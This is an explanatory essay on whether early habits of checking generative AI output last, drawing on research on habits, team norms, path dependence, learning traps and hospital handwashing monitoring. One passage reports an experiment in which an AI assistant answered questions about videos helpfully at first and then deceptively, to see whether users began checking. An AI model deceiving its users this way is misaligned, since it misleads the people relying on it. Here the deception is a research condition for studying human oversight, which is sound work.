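# Whether early habits of checking AI output last

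## What it would mean for early checking habits to last

Organisations that adopt generative AI rely largely on their own staff to find its mistakes. Staff soon settle on how much of its output to check and how, often without instructions. Psychologists, organisation scholars and researchers in human-computer interaction have each studied parts of what happens afterwards, but it is much less clear whether these first practices last and, if they do, whether they last because they came first.

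In an invented example, a policy team of eight gets an AI tool that drafts briefing notes. In week one, all eight read every draft line by line and open the sources. By week ten, seven skim and one still opens the sources. Real users describe the same drift. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes a respondent to its US survey who wrote "At first I would check the results of AI" and had since come to trust it.

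The seven skimmers may have tired of checking, or they may have correctly noticed that the drafts were nearly always right. Their colleague may be careful because of what happened in week one, or she may have been a careful reader long before the tool arrived. A manager who looks only at week ten can't tell which explanations are true, and the right remedy depends on which are.

### What counts as checking

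Verification, or checking, means a person testing an AI output or action before relying on it, for example by reading it closely, comparing it with a source, or running a test. The checking rate is the share of outputs that a person checks. The catch rate is the share of errors, real or planted, that a person finds. A planted error is a mistake that someone deliberately inserts into the work.

Many published figures that look like checking rates don't measure the share of outputs people check. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in May 2025 and got 890 usable answers to an open question about checking. About 75% of those answers described checking at least sometimes, and 13% said "always". These are shares of people, so they don't show whether a person who checks "sometimes" tests half of the outputs or one in fifty.

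Observed behaviour can differ a lot from such answers. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots that cite sources. ChatGPT's users engaged with the references most, but even they hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. The two results don't strictly conflict, since a search in another window would not register as a click. Still, self-reports are a poor substitute for measuring how often people check.

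People with the same checking rate can also have different catch rates. Suppose the policy team handles 40 drafts a week, four of which contain a serious error that a close reading would always reveal. Someone who reads ten drafts at random has a checking rate of 25% and will catch one error on average. Someone who reads the ten drafts on unfamiliar topics has the same checking rate, but will catch 75% of the errors if three of the four are in those drafts. So when checking falls from 100% to 25%, people may miss many more errors or only a few more, depending on which drafts they stop checking. They can also choose the wrong drafts to check. In 11% of the answers that Kelley and colleagues analysed, people described checking when a result looked suspicious, which would miss errors that look fine.

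In the clearest measured case, the opposite happened, and people checked about as often but caught far more defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on request. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but broke one of the requirements. Participants checked beyond those tests in 91.7% of such tasks in the first round and 91.4% in the second, but the share of hidden defects they found and fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%.

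Participants seem to have become better at choosing what to check and at interpreting the results. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Some of the improvement may be specific to the laboratory, because participants saw their first-round results before the second round, and one said afterwards that they had begun to suspect a trap. Confidence ratings were little help as a substitute measure, since participants gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect.

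### Habit, routine and norm

*On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* distinguishes everyday definitions of habit, which mainly describe frequent or persistent behaviour, from scientific ones, which add a claim about its cause. In the scientific sense, a habit is a response that a person has learned by repetition and that a familiar situation triggers with little deliberation. Nilsen, Roback and colleagues (2012) apply this idea to doctors and nurses in *Creatures of habit*, and stress that frequent behaviour need not be habitual. For example, a colleague who opens the sources every morning because she weighs the risk each time does not have a habit of checking in this sense.

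Routines are repetitive, recognisable patterns of interdependent action by multiple actors, according to a standard definition by the organisation scholars Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland, given on Michigan State University's research site *Organizational Routines*. If one member of the policy team drafts with the tool, a second compares the draft with its sources and a third signs it off, that sequence is a routine. *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, by Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, describes how people repair and extend routines as they carry them out. A routine can therefore keep its name for years while the people involved gradually check less.

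A norm is a shared expectation in a group about what its members should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes norms from mere regularities, such as brushing one's teeth in the morning. Nearly everyone does it, but nobody does it because they expect others to. Checking is a norm in the policy team if members check partly because they believe their colleagues check and would disapprove of anyone who didn't.

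These distinctions matter because different events end each pattern. Redesigning a screen may break a habit by removing its cue, and Nilsen and colleagues argue that people think about the behaviour again for a period after such a disruption. The same redesign might not affect a norm. People also take their habits with them when they leave, but newcomers can learn a routine or a norm from colleagues who weren't there in the first weeks. So even if a study of individuals working alone finds that early practice fades, the result may be weak evidence about teams.

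### Three explanations and what each predicts

Lock-in means that the level of checking in the first weeks or months after a person or group gets the system causes the later level, even after the early conditions have ended. If lock-in explains the careful colleague, she would be skimming today had she started in a team that skimmed. The mechanism could be habit, the effort of changing a routine, or a norm that nobody wants to break first. Under lock-in, her checking stays roughly the same when conditions change.

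Decay means that people check less as they use a tool more, whatever level of checking they started from. Boredom and competing work are the obvious possible causes. Under decay, a strict start raises the initial level of checking but does not prevent the decline, and an increase in the tool's errors is not enough by itself to restore checking.

Updating means that users check more or less depending on how reliable they have found the tool. This can look just like decay while the tool works well, but checking should recover if the tool gets worse. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant answered questions about videos, helpfully at first and then deceptively. The share of cases in which people asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos, and from 9.9%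 to 13.8% for long ones. So some people did update, but most did not check even then, and over the rounds more participants went straight to the assistant without watching the relevant part of the video.

Automation complacency, the reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually worked, has features of both decay and updating. Checking a reliable machine less often can be sensible, and some researchers use the word only for monitoring that falls below the best level for the situation. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Updating alone does not easily explain this pattern, since an operator who was only updating should not monitor a machine so much less when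 busy with other tasks.

Users' own accounts seldom settle whether they check less because of updating or decay. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The first half describes updating and the second half something closer to decay. A flat checking rate is also hard to interpret, because it is equally consistent with lock-in and with updating on a tool whose error rate has not changed.

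### The carry-over test

A carry-over test can distinguish between the explanations. Researchers give two groups different early conditions, then identical ones, and measure whether their checking still differs. Suppose they randomly assign sixteen policy teams to two groups. For the first eight weeks, group A must check every draft, while group B has no rule. The rule then ends, and both groups work with the same tool on the same kind of task. After week 30, the tool starts to make more errors, which both groups can see. All the numbers below are invented.

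| Explanation | Week 8: rule for A only | Week 30: same conditions | Week 40: more errors for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | A 90%, B 40% | A 85%, B 40% | A 85%, B 40% |
| Decay | A 90%, B 40% | A 14%, B 6% | A 6%, B 3% |
| Updating | A 90%, B 40% | A 25%, B 25% | A 60%, B 60% |

A lasting gap between the groups points to lock-in. If the gap closes, the last column distinguishes updating, where checking recovers, from decay, where it keeps falling. Real results will probably mix these patterns. For example, checking might decline across the groups while part of the gap remains.

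The decay row assumes that each group loses 8% of its remaining checking every week after week 8. At week 12, group A would be at 64% and group B at 29%, a 35-point gap that could be mistaken for lock-in. Several later measurements are needed to see whether the gap is shrinking. Most research doesn't follow people for that long; de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions measure their effects within a single session.

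What the researchers vary in the early period also matters. Suppose they vary the tool itself, so that each person in group A sees 10 errors in the first 50 drafts and each person in group B sees one. Both groups then work through 200 more drafts containing 10 errors. A person in group A who keeps count has seen 20 errors in 250 drafts, or 8%, and a person in group B has seen 11, or 4.4%. If nobody has told them that the tool changed, group A can reasonably go on checking more than group B. The early period still affects their checking through the evidence it gave them, and this effect should fade as they see more drafts.

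Varying a rule avoids most, but not all, of this problem. People may infer from a strict rule that the tool is risky. Group B will also have seen fewer of the tool's errors because it checked less. In the extreme case, its members fall into a learning trap, where they stop checking after a run of good results and so miss the evidence that checking is still needed. An observer could mistake this for lock-in. Showing both groups the same record of the tool's errors at the changeover would help distinguish lock-in from a lack of information, since people who only lack information should respond to the record.

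### Two recurring confounds

Most of the evidence comes from observing users over time, without random assignment. One recurring problem is that people differ, and those who keep using a tool differ from those who quit.

The economist Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, used urns to explain two reasons why past behavior can predict future behavior. Each person draws from an urn of red and black balls, and drawing red stands for checking a draft. In the first case, the urns differ from the start and people always put the ball back. Those who drew red more often in the past will draw it more often in future, because their urns held more red all along. In the second case, the urns start out identical, but every red draw adds new red balls, so past draws change future ones as well as predicting them. Heckman calls this true state dependence, and lock-in is an instance of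 it. He studied married women's employment and found that methods which controlled poorly for differences between people greatly overstated the effect of past work on present work. A correlation between checking in week one and checking in week forty could overstate the effect of early checking in the same way.

Average checking rates can also fall because careful users quit. Imagine ten users, five of whom check 80% of outputs and five 20%, for an average of 50%. Four of the careful users give up the tool because checking takes up the time it saves them. The average among the remaining six is 30%, though none of them checks less than before. Comparisons of long-standing and new users carry a similar risk. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) shows that longer-standing users of its Claude assistant get successful responses more often, which Anthropic attributes to the habits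 and strategies they have developed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, Anthropic acknowledges that differences between earlier and later adopters probably play a part.

The other confound is that the tool may improve during the study. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog summary of Anthropic's figures on its own engineers, reports that success on the hardest coding tasks doubled between August and December while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The engineers may have grown lax, or they may have responded sensibly to a better tool. Interventions are not quite checks, but a decline in checking would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

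Each of the usual remedies leaves one problem unsolved. Following the same people for a year removes differences between people but cannot separate the effect of their experience from that of product updates. Comparing veterans with newcomers in the same week holds the product constant but reintroduces differences between people. A carry-over test with random assignment deals with both problems, provided that few people drop out and the early rule does not drive the less patient ones away.

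### Where the effort should go

If early checking habits lock in, an organisation with a fixed amount of supervisors' time should use most of it in the first weeks. The benefits of a demanding start would continue after the supervision ends, and a lax start would be hard to undo.

If the habit decays, the same demanding start is a poor use of time. At the 8% weekly loss in the invented example, half of the extra checking that the rule produced is gone in a little over eight weeks. The time is better spent on upkeep, which probably has to vary, since de Jong warns that people who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to answer it without thinking.

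If checking changes through updating, what people know about the tool's errors matters most. The policy team would do better with a running record of the mistakes found in its drafts, sorted by type of task, and a quick warning whenever a new version behaves differently. If the record shows that drafts on routine topics are nearly always right, skimming them in week ten may be the correct decision.

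## Theories of why early practice might persist

A gap that survived a carry-over test would show that early checking lasts, but not why. Psychologists have a theory of how repetition turns an act into a habit, and small-group researchers have one of how first meetings set norms. Organisation theorists explain how staffing and deadlines adjust to an established way of working. A fourth explanation requires neither habit nor social pressure, only that a person learns about errors solely from her own checks. All four explanations predate generative AI, so applying them to checking its output requires some inference.

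### Habit learning

According to Wood and Rünger's *Psychology of Habit* (2016), habits form when people repeat a response in the same setting and are rewarded for it. Each repetition slightly strengthens the association between setting and response. Once the association is strong, short-term changes in what the person wants or what the act achieves barely affect the response. In one study they describe, cinema-goers with a strong popcorn habit ate more than those with a weak one, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. In a campus meeting room, people with the same strong habit ate little of the stale popcorn.

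In the policy team, the cue might be a finished draft on the screen, and the response might be to glance at the first paragraph and click "accept". After enough repetitions, the skimmers may keep skimming when the tool gets worse, even if they know it has.

Habits strengthen more slowly as they are repeated. Wood and Rünger attribute part of habit learning to a dopamine signal that follows an unexpected reward, and this signal weakens as the reward becomes familiar. In a simple model of the slowdown, each repetition closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to full strength. If that fraction is 5% (an invented figure), 14 repetitions take the habit halfway and 45 take it to 90%, while the next 45 add only nine points. Real habits take anything from weeks to many months to form, but in this model the early repetitions add most of the strength. *A new look at habits and the habit-goal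 interface* describes habit associations as hardly shifting after infrequent contrary acts, so someone who usually skims AI drafts but reads one properly after a scare will probably soon go back to skimming.

Habit learning could favour skipping checks over doing them, even in a person who cares about accuracy, because skipping saves a few minutes immediately, every time. The benefit of checking is visible only when a check finds an error, and if 2% of drafts contain one, 49 in 50 careful checks on average find nothing. The harm from a missed error may appear weeks later, and it often falls on someone else.

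Checking can become a habit too. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) quotes a student who had run into fabricated references and now always asks for a link and confirms that the paper exists. This check is quick and has an obvious cue. Judging whether the paper supports the claim is less likely to become a habit, since Wood and Rünger report that people who plan and weigh outcomes tend not to form habits even after much repetition. Someone might therefore keep opening sources out of habit long after she has stopped thinking about them, and so check as often as before but catch a smaller share of the errors.

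Asking people won't easily show which of these explanations is right. Wood and Rünger found that people with strong habits were more certain of their intentions and saw their behaviour as more guided by goals, even though intentions predicted strongly habitual behaviour poorly. A long-standing user who says she skims because the tool has proved reliable may be skimming out of habit, even if she sincerely believes her explanation.

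### Norms from the first meeting

Groups can also have something like habits. *Habitual routines in task-performing groups* (Gersick and Hackman, 1990) defines a habitual routine as a pattern that a group repeats whenever a situation recurs, without choosing it over the alternatives. One of its examples is the Air Florida jet that crashed into the Potomac in January 1982. As the pilots went through a checklist in a snowstorm, one read out "anti-ice" and the other answered "off", the usual answer for a crew accustomed to warm weather. They carried out the check without considering the answer.

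A team's habit of light checking can start with a small event. For example, a policy team's manager might scroll through the first AI draft in front of everyone and say it looks fine. The others infer how much reading she expects, and nobody objects. Objecting becomes more awkward each week, because by week ten, proposing to open the sources implies that the whole team has been careless.

In *Time and transition*, Gersick (1988) followed eight project teams from start to finish. Each settled on an approach at its first meeting and kept it until about halfway to its deadline, when it dropped much of the old approach and reorganised. This supports the idea that first meetings shape later work, but only for a limited time. A team that uses an AI tool indefinitely has no halfway point, so it might keep its first approach for longer. However, Gersick meant the study to generate hypotheses rather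 than to test them.

People also bring norms with them from earlier work. Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026), in *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, interviewed four participants from different teams at a two-day AI hackathon. No team had rules on AI use, yet all four participants described checking or adjusting its output, and the researchers concluded that they had brought the practice from their everyday work. One spoke of "group pressure" to understand one's own code. If this is typical, early checking may reflect what a group's members did before they met, and its persistence would be weak evidence that the first meeting shaped it. The practice also weakened under time pressure, as when a student who normally asked for small, reviewable pieces of code let the AI write bigger ones during the event.

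Whether a norm can sustain itself depends on how strongly people follow each other. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated people who repeatedly solve a task alone, accept an AI answer unchecked or verify it. Seeing others accept answers unchecked makes doing so more attractive. A simplified version of the model comes down to one equation for u, the share of people who accept answers unchecked:

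u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

Here s is the strength of the social pull, c is the advantage of being careful, and θ measures how reliably people choose the option that is better for them. With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the group can settle at either u = 7% or u = 93%. Two groups of identical people with the same tool could then stay at these different levels purely because they started at different values of u, which would be lock-in.

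The conditions are narrow, however. With those values of θ and s, groups can end up in different places only if the advantage of being careful lies between about 0.26 and 0.34. In the full simulation, whose 400 people differed in ability and trust, Biswas found no such split. Populations that started out trusting ended at the same level of checking as those that started out distrustful. As the social pull to imitate others rose from zero to 0.6, verification fell from 29% of choices to 0.2%.

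### Routines and path dependence

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), wrote that a firm stores what it knows how to do in its routines. They also described a routine as a kind of truce between people whose interests conflict. In the policy team, the manager gets her briefing notes on time and the staff get a bearable workload. Most people would rather not reopen that arrangement by asking how much everyone should check.

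Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, divide path dependence into three phases, which makes it a more specific claim than "history matters". At first many options are open, and nobody can predict which one the organisation will settle on. Then some event sets off a self-reinforcing process, in which each use of a practice makes its next use more attractive. Eventually the organisation is locked in and can't easily switch, even to a better option, although people still vary how they carry out the practice within limits that Sydow and colleagues call a corridor.

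They name four self-reinforcing mechanisms, and it isn't hard to imagine each of them working in favour of skimming:

- **Coordination effects:** once colleagues plan around a draft that is ready in ten minutes, someone who takes an hour holds them all up.
- **Complementarity:** deadlines, staffing and targets adjust to the faster pace, and each makes the others harder to change.
- **Learning effects:** staff get quicker at prompting and skimming, while their skill at tracing claims to sources gets rusty.
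- **Adaptive expectations:** each person skims partly because she expects the others to, and doesn't want to be the slow one.

Early practice probably persists mainly through complementarity, meaning that other decisions, such as staffing and workload, are made to fit it. Suppose a team of eight handles 40 drafts a week, and a full check takes an hour while a skim takes ten minutes. Skimming saves the team about 33 hours a week, nearly one person's working week. When someone leaves, the manager doesn't replace them, and the department starts asking for 60 drafts a week. Full checking would now take 60 hours a week in a team of seven, where it once took 40 in a team of eight. Going back to full checking is now much harder than keeping it would have been, even though nobody decided to abandon it.

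*On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020) discusses a similar real case outside AI, from a study of extra-long working hours. Recruitment, project pricing and the scheduling of internal meetings all came to reflect the long hours. By then, an employee who wanted to leave at five would be working fewer hours than the client's price was based on.

Path dependence gives only limited support for starting with strict checks, because the outcome depends on which practice starts to reinforce itself, not on which came first. Skimming has an advantage because it frees hours that other people soon find uses for. Careful reading could still reinforce itself if, for example, the team's clients paid extra for source-checked notes and the team hired people to produce them. Sydow and colleagues also describe path dependence as "more the exception than the rule",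 and would want evidence of a self-reinforcing mechanism before calling a persistent practice path-dependent.

A manager also can't rely on an order alone. Sydow and colleagues cite a computer simulation by Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau in which formal rules dominated at first, but their influence faded and the self-reinforcing process gradually became dominant. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that a rule to check all AI output would need deadlines and staffing that allow time for checking.

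### The learning trap

Unlike the mechanisms so far, the learning trap requires the worker to be wrong about the tool, which can happen even if she draws sensible conclusions from everything she sees. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. People who repeat what went well and avoid what went badly stop collecting information about whatever they avoid. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that such learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. A worker who overrates the value of checking keeps checking, finds few errors and corrects her estimate, while one who underrates it stops checking and so never discovers her mistake.

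Suppose a check costs £4 of a worker's time, a missed error costs £400, and checks catch every error. Checking then saves money on average if more than 1% of outputs contain an error. The worker does not know the error rate, but initially estimates it at 5%. Her starting belief is a Beta(1,19) distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a rate, which here is equivalent to having seen one error in 20 outputs.

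After n checks that find no errors, her estimate of the error rate is 1/(20 + n). It first falls below 1% after the 81st clean check, and she stops checking. If the true rate is 2%, stopping is a mistake, because each unchecked output costs £8 on average and a check costs £4. At that rate, the chance of 81 clean checks in a row is 0.98^81, or about 19%, so about one worker in five stops wrongly after a first clean run. Because she no longer checks, she sees no evidence that would correct her estimate.

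Some of the others stop later. A worker who has found one error reaches the threshold after 181 checks, and one who has found two reaches it after 281. Across all possible stopping points, about 27% of workers eventually stop wrongly. Nearly three quarters of them do so on the first clean run, because a belief based on few outputs changes most easily. The early period can therefore matter even without habit or norms. A rule that everyone check the first 300 outputs before deciding for themselves would cut the share who ever stop wrongly from 27% to about 9%. The rule would be wasteful with a very good tool, though. At a true error rate of 0.1%, those 300 checks would cost £1,200 and prevent about £120 of losses.

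The example assumes that the worker ignores the value of information and considers only whether the next check will pay for itself. After 81 clean checks, one more check loses her about 4p on average. But it has roughly a 1% chance of finding an error, which would raise her estimate to 2% and make each later check worth about £3.84 after its cost. That chance is worth almost 4p for each remaining output, so she only has to look two outputs ahead to see that she should keep checking. A worker who looked further ahead would check for much longer and fall into the trap less often, although she could still stop at the wrong time.

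The other important assumption is that she learns about errors only by checking. In a real office, someone would presumably notice a missed error that costs £400, but it might not be her. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants adjusted to an assistant's quality only if they received explicit feedback on the right answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people just as well as one that had always been right. So people may learn very little about how good a tool is just by using it.

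The problem remains when people check less often instead of stopping. Denrell extends the argument to learners who take smaller samples of options they think are inferior. At a 2% error rate, someone who checks every output finds an error about once in 50 outputs, while someone who checks one in ten finds one about once in 500.

### Why practice might not persist

Other theorists doubt that early practice is so durable. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, distinguish the ostensive aspect of a routine, its general idea, from the performative aspect, what particular people do on a particular day. In the policy team, the general idea might be that two people check every note. Each performance differs a little, and what people learn from one can change how they understand the routine. A colleague might find a quick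 way to spot invented citations that everyone then adopts, or the second check might be reduced to initialling the note, so how the team checked notes in its first week would be a poor guide to how it checks them in its fortieth.

*Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005) describes routines as often being "effortful accomplishments". If keeping a routine the same takes work, a strict checking practice will not continue on its own once the people doing that work turn to something else.

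The disagreement with path dependence is mostly about whether small variations add up to significant change. Sydow and colleagues accept that people vary what they do, but think a locked-in path constrains them too much for this to happen. Both sides may be right about different periods. In the first weeks, little else depends on how fast the team works, so its practice can change easily. Once budgets and headcount are based on a certain pace, moving towards more checking gets harder, although moving towards even less probably doesn't.

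Habit theory also gives a reason to doubt that early practice persists, because habits weaken outside their usual setting, as the popcorn habit did in the meeting room. Wood and Rünger describe research by Verplanken and others on habit discontinuity, the idea that people can act on new intentions more easily after moving house or changing jobs, when the old cues are gone. AI tools change often, so perhaps no habit of checking or skimming has time to settle. But old associations can survive and return when the old cues do, and a redesign may break the careful colleague's habit of checking as well as everyone else's habit of skimming.

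An update to an AI system can also give users a reason to check more without disrupting their habit of skimming. For example, a new model may make more errors on some tasks while the screen, and every cue that prompts a user to skim, stays the same. Conversely, a new screen for the same model disrupts habits when users have no new reason to check more.

### What would reopen a settled practice

If early practice persists out of habit, something has to interrupt the habit for the practice to change. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation, and looks for another only when he finds it blocked. A screen that won't accept a draft until the user has opened a source might interrupt a habit in the same way. Reminders to be careful would probably do less. In experiments on travel choices that Wood and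 Rünger describe, people whose attention was drawn to the decision chose alternatives for a while, then returned to their habitual choice.

Gersick and Hackman list several occasions when a group's norms can reopen to change: an unfamiliar situation, a failure, a milestone in the work, an intervention that draws attention to the norm, and a change in the group's structure. For the policy team, the end of a pilot or the arrival of two new members might be such an occasion. Zellmer-Bruhn, Waller and Ancona (2004), in *The Effect of Temporal Entrainment on the Ability of Teams to Change*, caution that a pause in the work is not enough alone, and that managers have to plan to use it. Letting people see each other check may also help. In a version of Biswas's simulation where checking had fallen to 4%, making checks highly visible raised it to almost 100%, whereas making them easier raised it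 only to 12%. The near-complete recovery required a strong visibility setting, and weaker visibility produced only a partial recovery.

A path-dependent practice is the hardest to change, because the people who follow it have come to depend on it. Sydow and colleagues think change usually requires a shock or an outsider's view, and then at least one better alternative that people are able to choose. The policy team would need the eighth post back, or fewer notes to write. If members skim because they expect everyone else to, they also need to be assured that the others will switch when they do. If they have lost the skill of tracing claims, the organisation may have to accept slower work while they relearn it.

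The learning trap should be the easiest to escape, because the worker lacks only information. Suppose an auditor checks 500 of the tool's outputs and finds ten errors. A worker who stopped checking after 81 outputs without an error, and who combines the audit with her own experience, will raise her estimate of the error rate from just under 1% to about 1.8% and start checking again. A worker who skims out of habit could accept the same findings and keep skimming.

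## Field measurements of habits and safety routines

Habits can explain lasting differences in checking only if they become established during the early period and persist after the rule or supervisor that prompted them is gone. Researchers have timed habit formation mainly for diet, exercise and other healthy behaviour. The best evidence on what happens after supervision ends comes from hospitals, where staff should clean their hands dozens of times a shift.

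### How long a habit takes to form

Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose a healthy act that they did not already do and tie it to a daily event. One example was eating a piece of fruit with lunch. For 84 days, the volunteers reported whether they had done it and rated how automatic it felt, on a scale that ran from 0 to 42. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

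A = a − b·e^(−ct)

Here A is the rating on day t, a is the plateau that the ratings approach, b is the total rise and c is the speed of that rise. With the median values (a = 35, b = 30, c = 0.042), the rating starts at 5, makes half of its rise in about 17 days and three quarters in about 33, and reaches 95% of the plateau around day 68. Across individuals, the median time to reach 95% was 66 days, with a range of 18 to 254.

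The 66-day figure applies only to people who succeeded. The curve fitted well for only 39 of the 82 volunteers who supplied enough data, and those 39 typically performed their act on 88% of days. Volunteers whose ratings never rose, or followed no clear curve, did so on about 60%. The study ended after 84 days, so any longer time is a projection. *The Shape of Habits*, a preprint on a replication at several research centres, notes that nobody had yet repeated the original study.

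Single lapses did little damage. Ratings dropped by an average of 0.29 points after a missed day, but were above their earlier level once the person had performed the act again. Early lapses did no more harm than late ones, though Lally and colleagues had only 140 lapses to analyse, too few to say much about timing.

Later research has not narrowed the range much. Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants and found only four that timed habit formation. Two reported medians, which were 59 days for healthy eating and 66 days in Lally's study. A study of daily stretching reported means of 106 days for people who stretched in the morning and 154 for people who stretched in the evening. In the fourth, participants' own estimates averaged 91 days. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days.

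Singh and colleagues conclude that health habits typically take two to five months to form. That seems a reasonable rough guide, but the evidence is thin. Only 23% of participants in the healthy-eating study reached its threshold for a habit. *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports that the stretching study followed 42 students for 90 days, so both of the study's averages are longer than the period it measured. Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies at high risk of bias. They also report that people formed stronger habits when they chose the act themselves, which is discouraging for a checking rule that an employer imposes.

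### Inferring habit from predictability

Buyalskaya and colleagues avoided questionnaires about automaticity, which depend on people noticing what they do without thinking. Their main paper, *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023), uses data on over 12 million gym check-ins and over 40 million occasions when hospital staff should have cleaned their hands. Radio badges recorded whether the staff did.

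The researchers reasoned that as a habit forms, regular cues come to control what a person does, so the behaviour becomes easier to predict. For each person, they trained a statistical model on about 85% of the record and tested it on the rest. The inputs to the gym model included the day of the week and the time since the last visit. Those for the hospital model included the room, the time since the shift began and the person's record on the previous shift. The researchers then tracked each person's predictability over time and treated the habit as formed once it levelled off.

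By this measure, the gym habit took about six months on average to form and the handwashing habit a few weeks, according to Caltech, where several of the researchers worked. Buyalskaya said that "there is no magic number for habit formation".

Some of the difference probably comes from counting in days. A nurse who has 50 occasions to wash per shift reaches 500 in ten shifts, whereas someone who goes to the gym three times a week makes fewer than 80 visits in six months. How many days an AI user takes to form a habit might likewise depend on how often outputs arrive. Each member of the policy team gets about one draft per working day, so Lally's 66 days would take about 13 weeks. A programmer who reviews dozens of suggestions a day might form a habit much sooner.

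There is some evidence that more predictable behaviour is more habitual. Gymgoers whose visits were more predictable responded less to a programme designed to increase their attendance, as habit theory would suggest, but they may already have been going as often as they could. In other tests, Buyalskaya and colleagues found no sign that habit had made people insensitive to changes in the behaviour's rewards.

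The strongest predictor of handwashing was the person's compliance on the previous shift. For every worker in the analysis, higher compliance on one shift predicted more handwashing on the next. This looks like early practice carrying forward. Stable differences between people can't explain it, because each person had a separate model. Temporary conditions can, since a month of short staffing would lower compliance on one shift and on the next. Buyalskaya and colleagues also left out the workers whose practice was most settled, those who washed on fewer than 20% or more than 80% of occasions, because the method predicts such lopsided records poorly.

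The few weeks also run from when the hospitals introduced the badges. Buyalskaya told Caltech that some staff may already have had the habit, and that the team treated the badges as a "shock" after which those staff might need to rebuild it. The badges were recording throughout, so the data don't show whether the habit could last without them.

### What happened when hospitals stopped monitoring

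Hospital hand hygiene is probably the closest well-measured analogue to checking AI output. It takes effort, it recurs all day, and a nurse who washes never sees the infection she prevented. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied the effect of monitoring badges from the same supplier in 71 hospital units over three and a half years. WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* reports that the data covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals. The units activated the monitoring system at different times over three years. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015) explain, in a conference abstract with the same title as the 2017 paper, that this let them separate the effect of monitoring from general trends in hygiene.

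UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that dispenser use rose from 28.4 to 46 uses per bed per day when staff began wearing monitoring badges. Staff without badges did not change. Use kept rising until month 20, then declined, and after three years it was back to its first-month level. The researchers calculated that it would take ten years in total for the gain to disappear.

RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) reports that 12 units at nine hospitals stopped using the monitoring badges, typically after a year, when budgets ran out; the 2015 abstract gives the number as nine units. Some of these hospitals kept counting dispenser use, which showed that handwashing became less frequent than it had been before monitoring began.

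The size of that shortfall is uncertain. UCLA Anderson Review reports 35 uses per bed per day before monitoring and 28.4 after it ended, a drop of 19%. RFID Journal reports compliance of about 46% before and 44% after. By RFID Journal's figures, handwashing roughly returned to its starting level, which is much less surprising.

None of the gain survived on either pair of figures, so the strict early period did not create a lasting habit in these units. Too little time to form a habit is an unlikely explanation, because the year of monitoring was longer than any of the individual times that Lally and colleagues estimated, and many times longer than the few weeks in which handwashing became predictable. Gradual decay is also unlikely, because a typical unit was still improving after a year.

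However, the units that stopped were not a random sample. A hospital that can't pay for badges may also be cutting staff, and busier nurses wash their hands less. Dispenser counts also fall when staff visit each bed less often. Neither problem seems likely to explain why the whole gain was lost, but either could explain a small drop below the starting level.

Another result from the same research team suggests that much of the hand washing never became habitual. UCLA Anderson Review reports that, in data on more than 4,000 people, caregivers' compliance on entering rooms fell from 43% to 35% over a 12-hour shift. A strong habit should weaken less than that when people are tired.

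### Did monitoring displace the wish to wash?

Staats and colleagues suggest that monitoring "crowded out" internal motivation. In their explanation, nurses first washed their hands because they cared about their patients, then because somebody might look at their records, and had neither reason once the badges were gone. Dai told WashU that the team had no data on the underlying psychology.

This explanation fits rather badly with their own finding that units with higher compliance before monitoring gained more from it than units with lower compliance. If badges displace internal motivation, the gain should arguably have been smallest where there was most motivation to displace. The finding isn't decisive, because the badges could have added more than they displaced, and good compliance beforehand may reflect strong group norms more than private motives.

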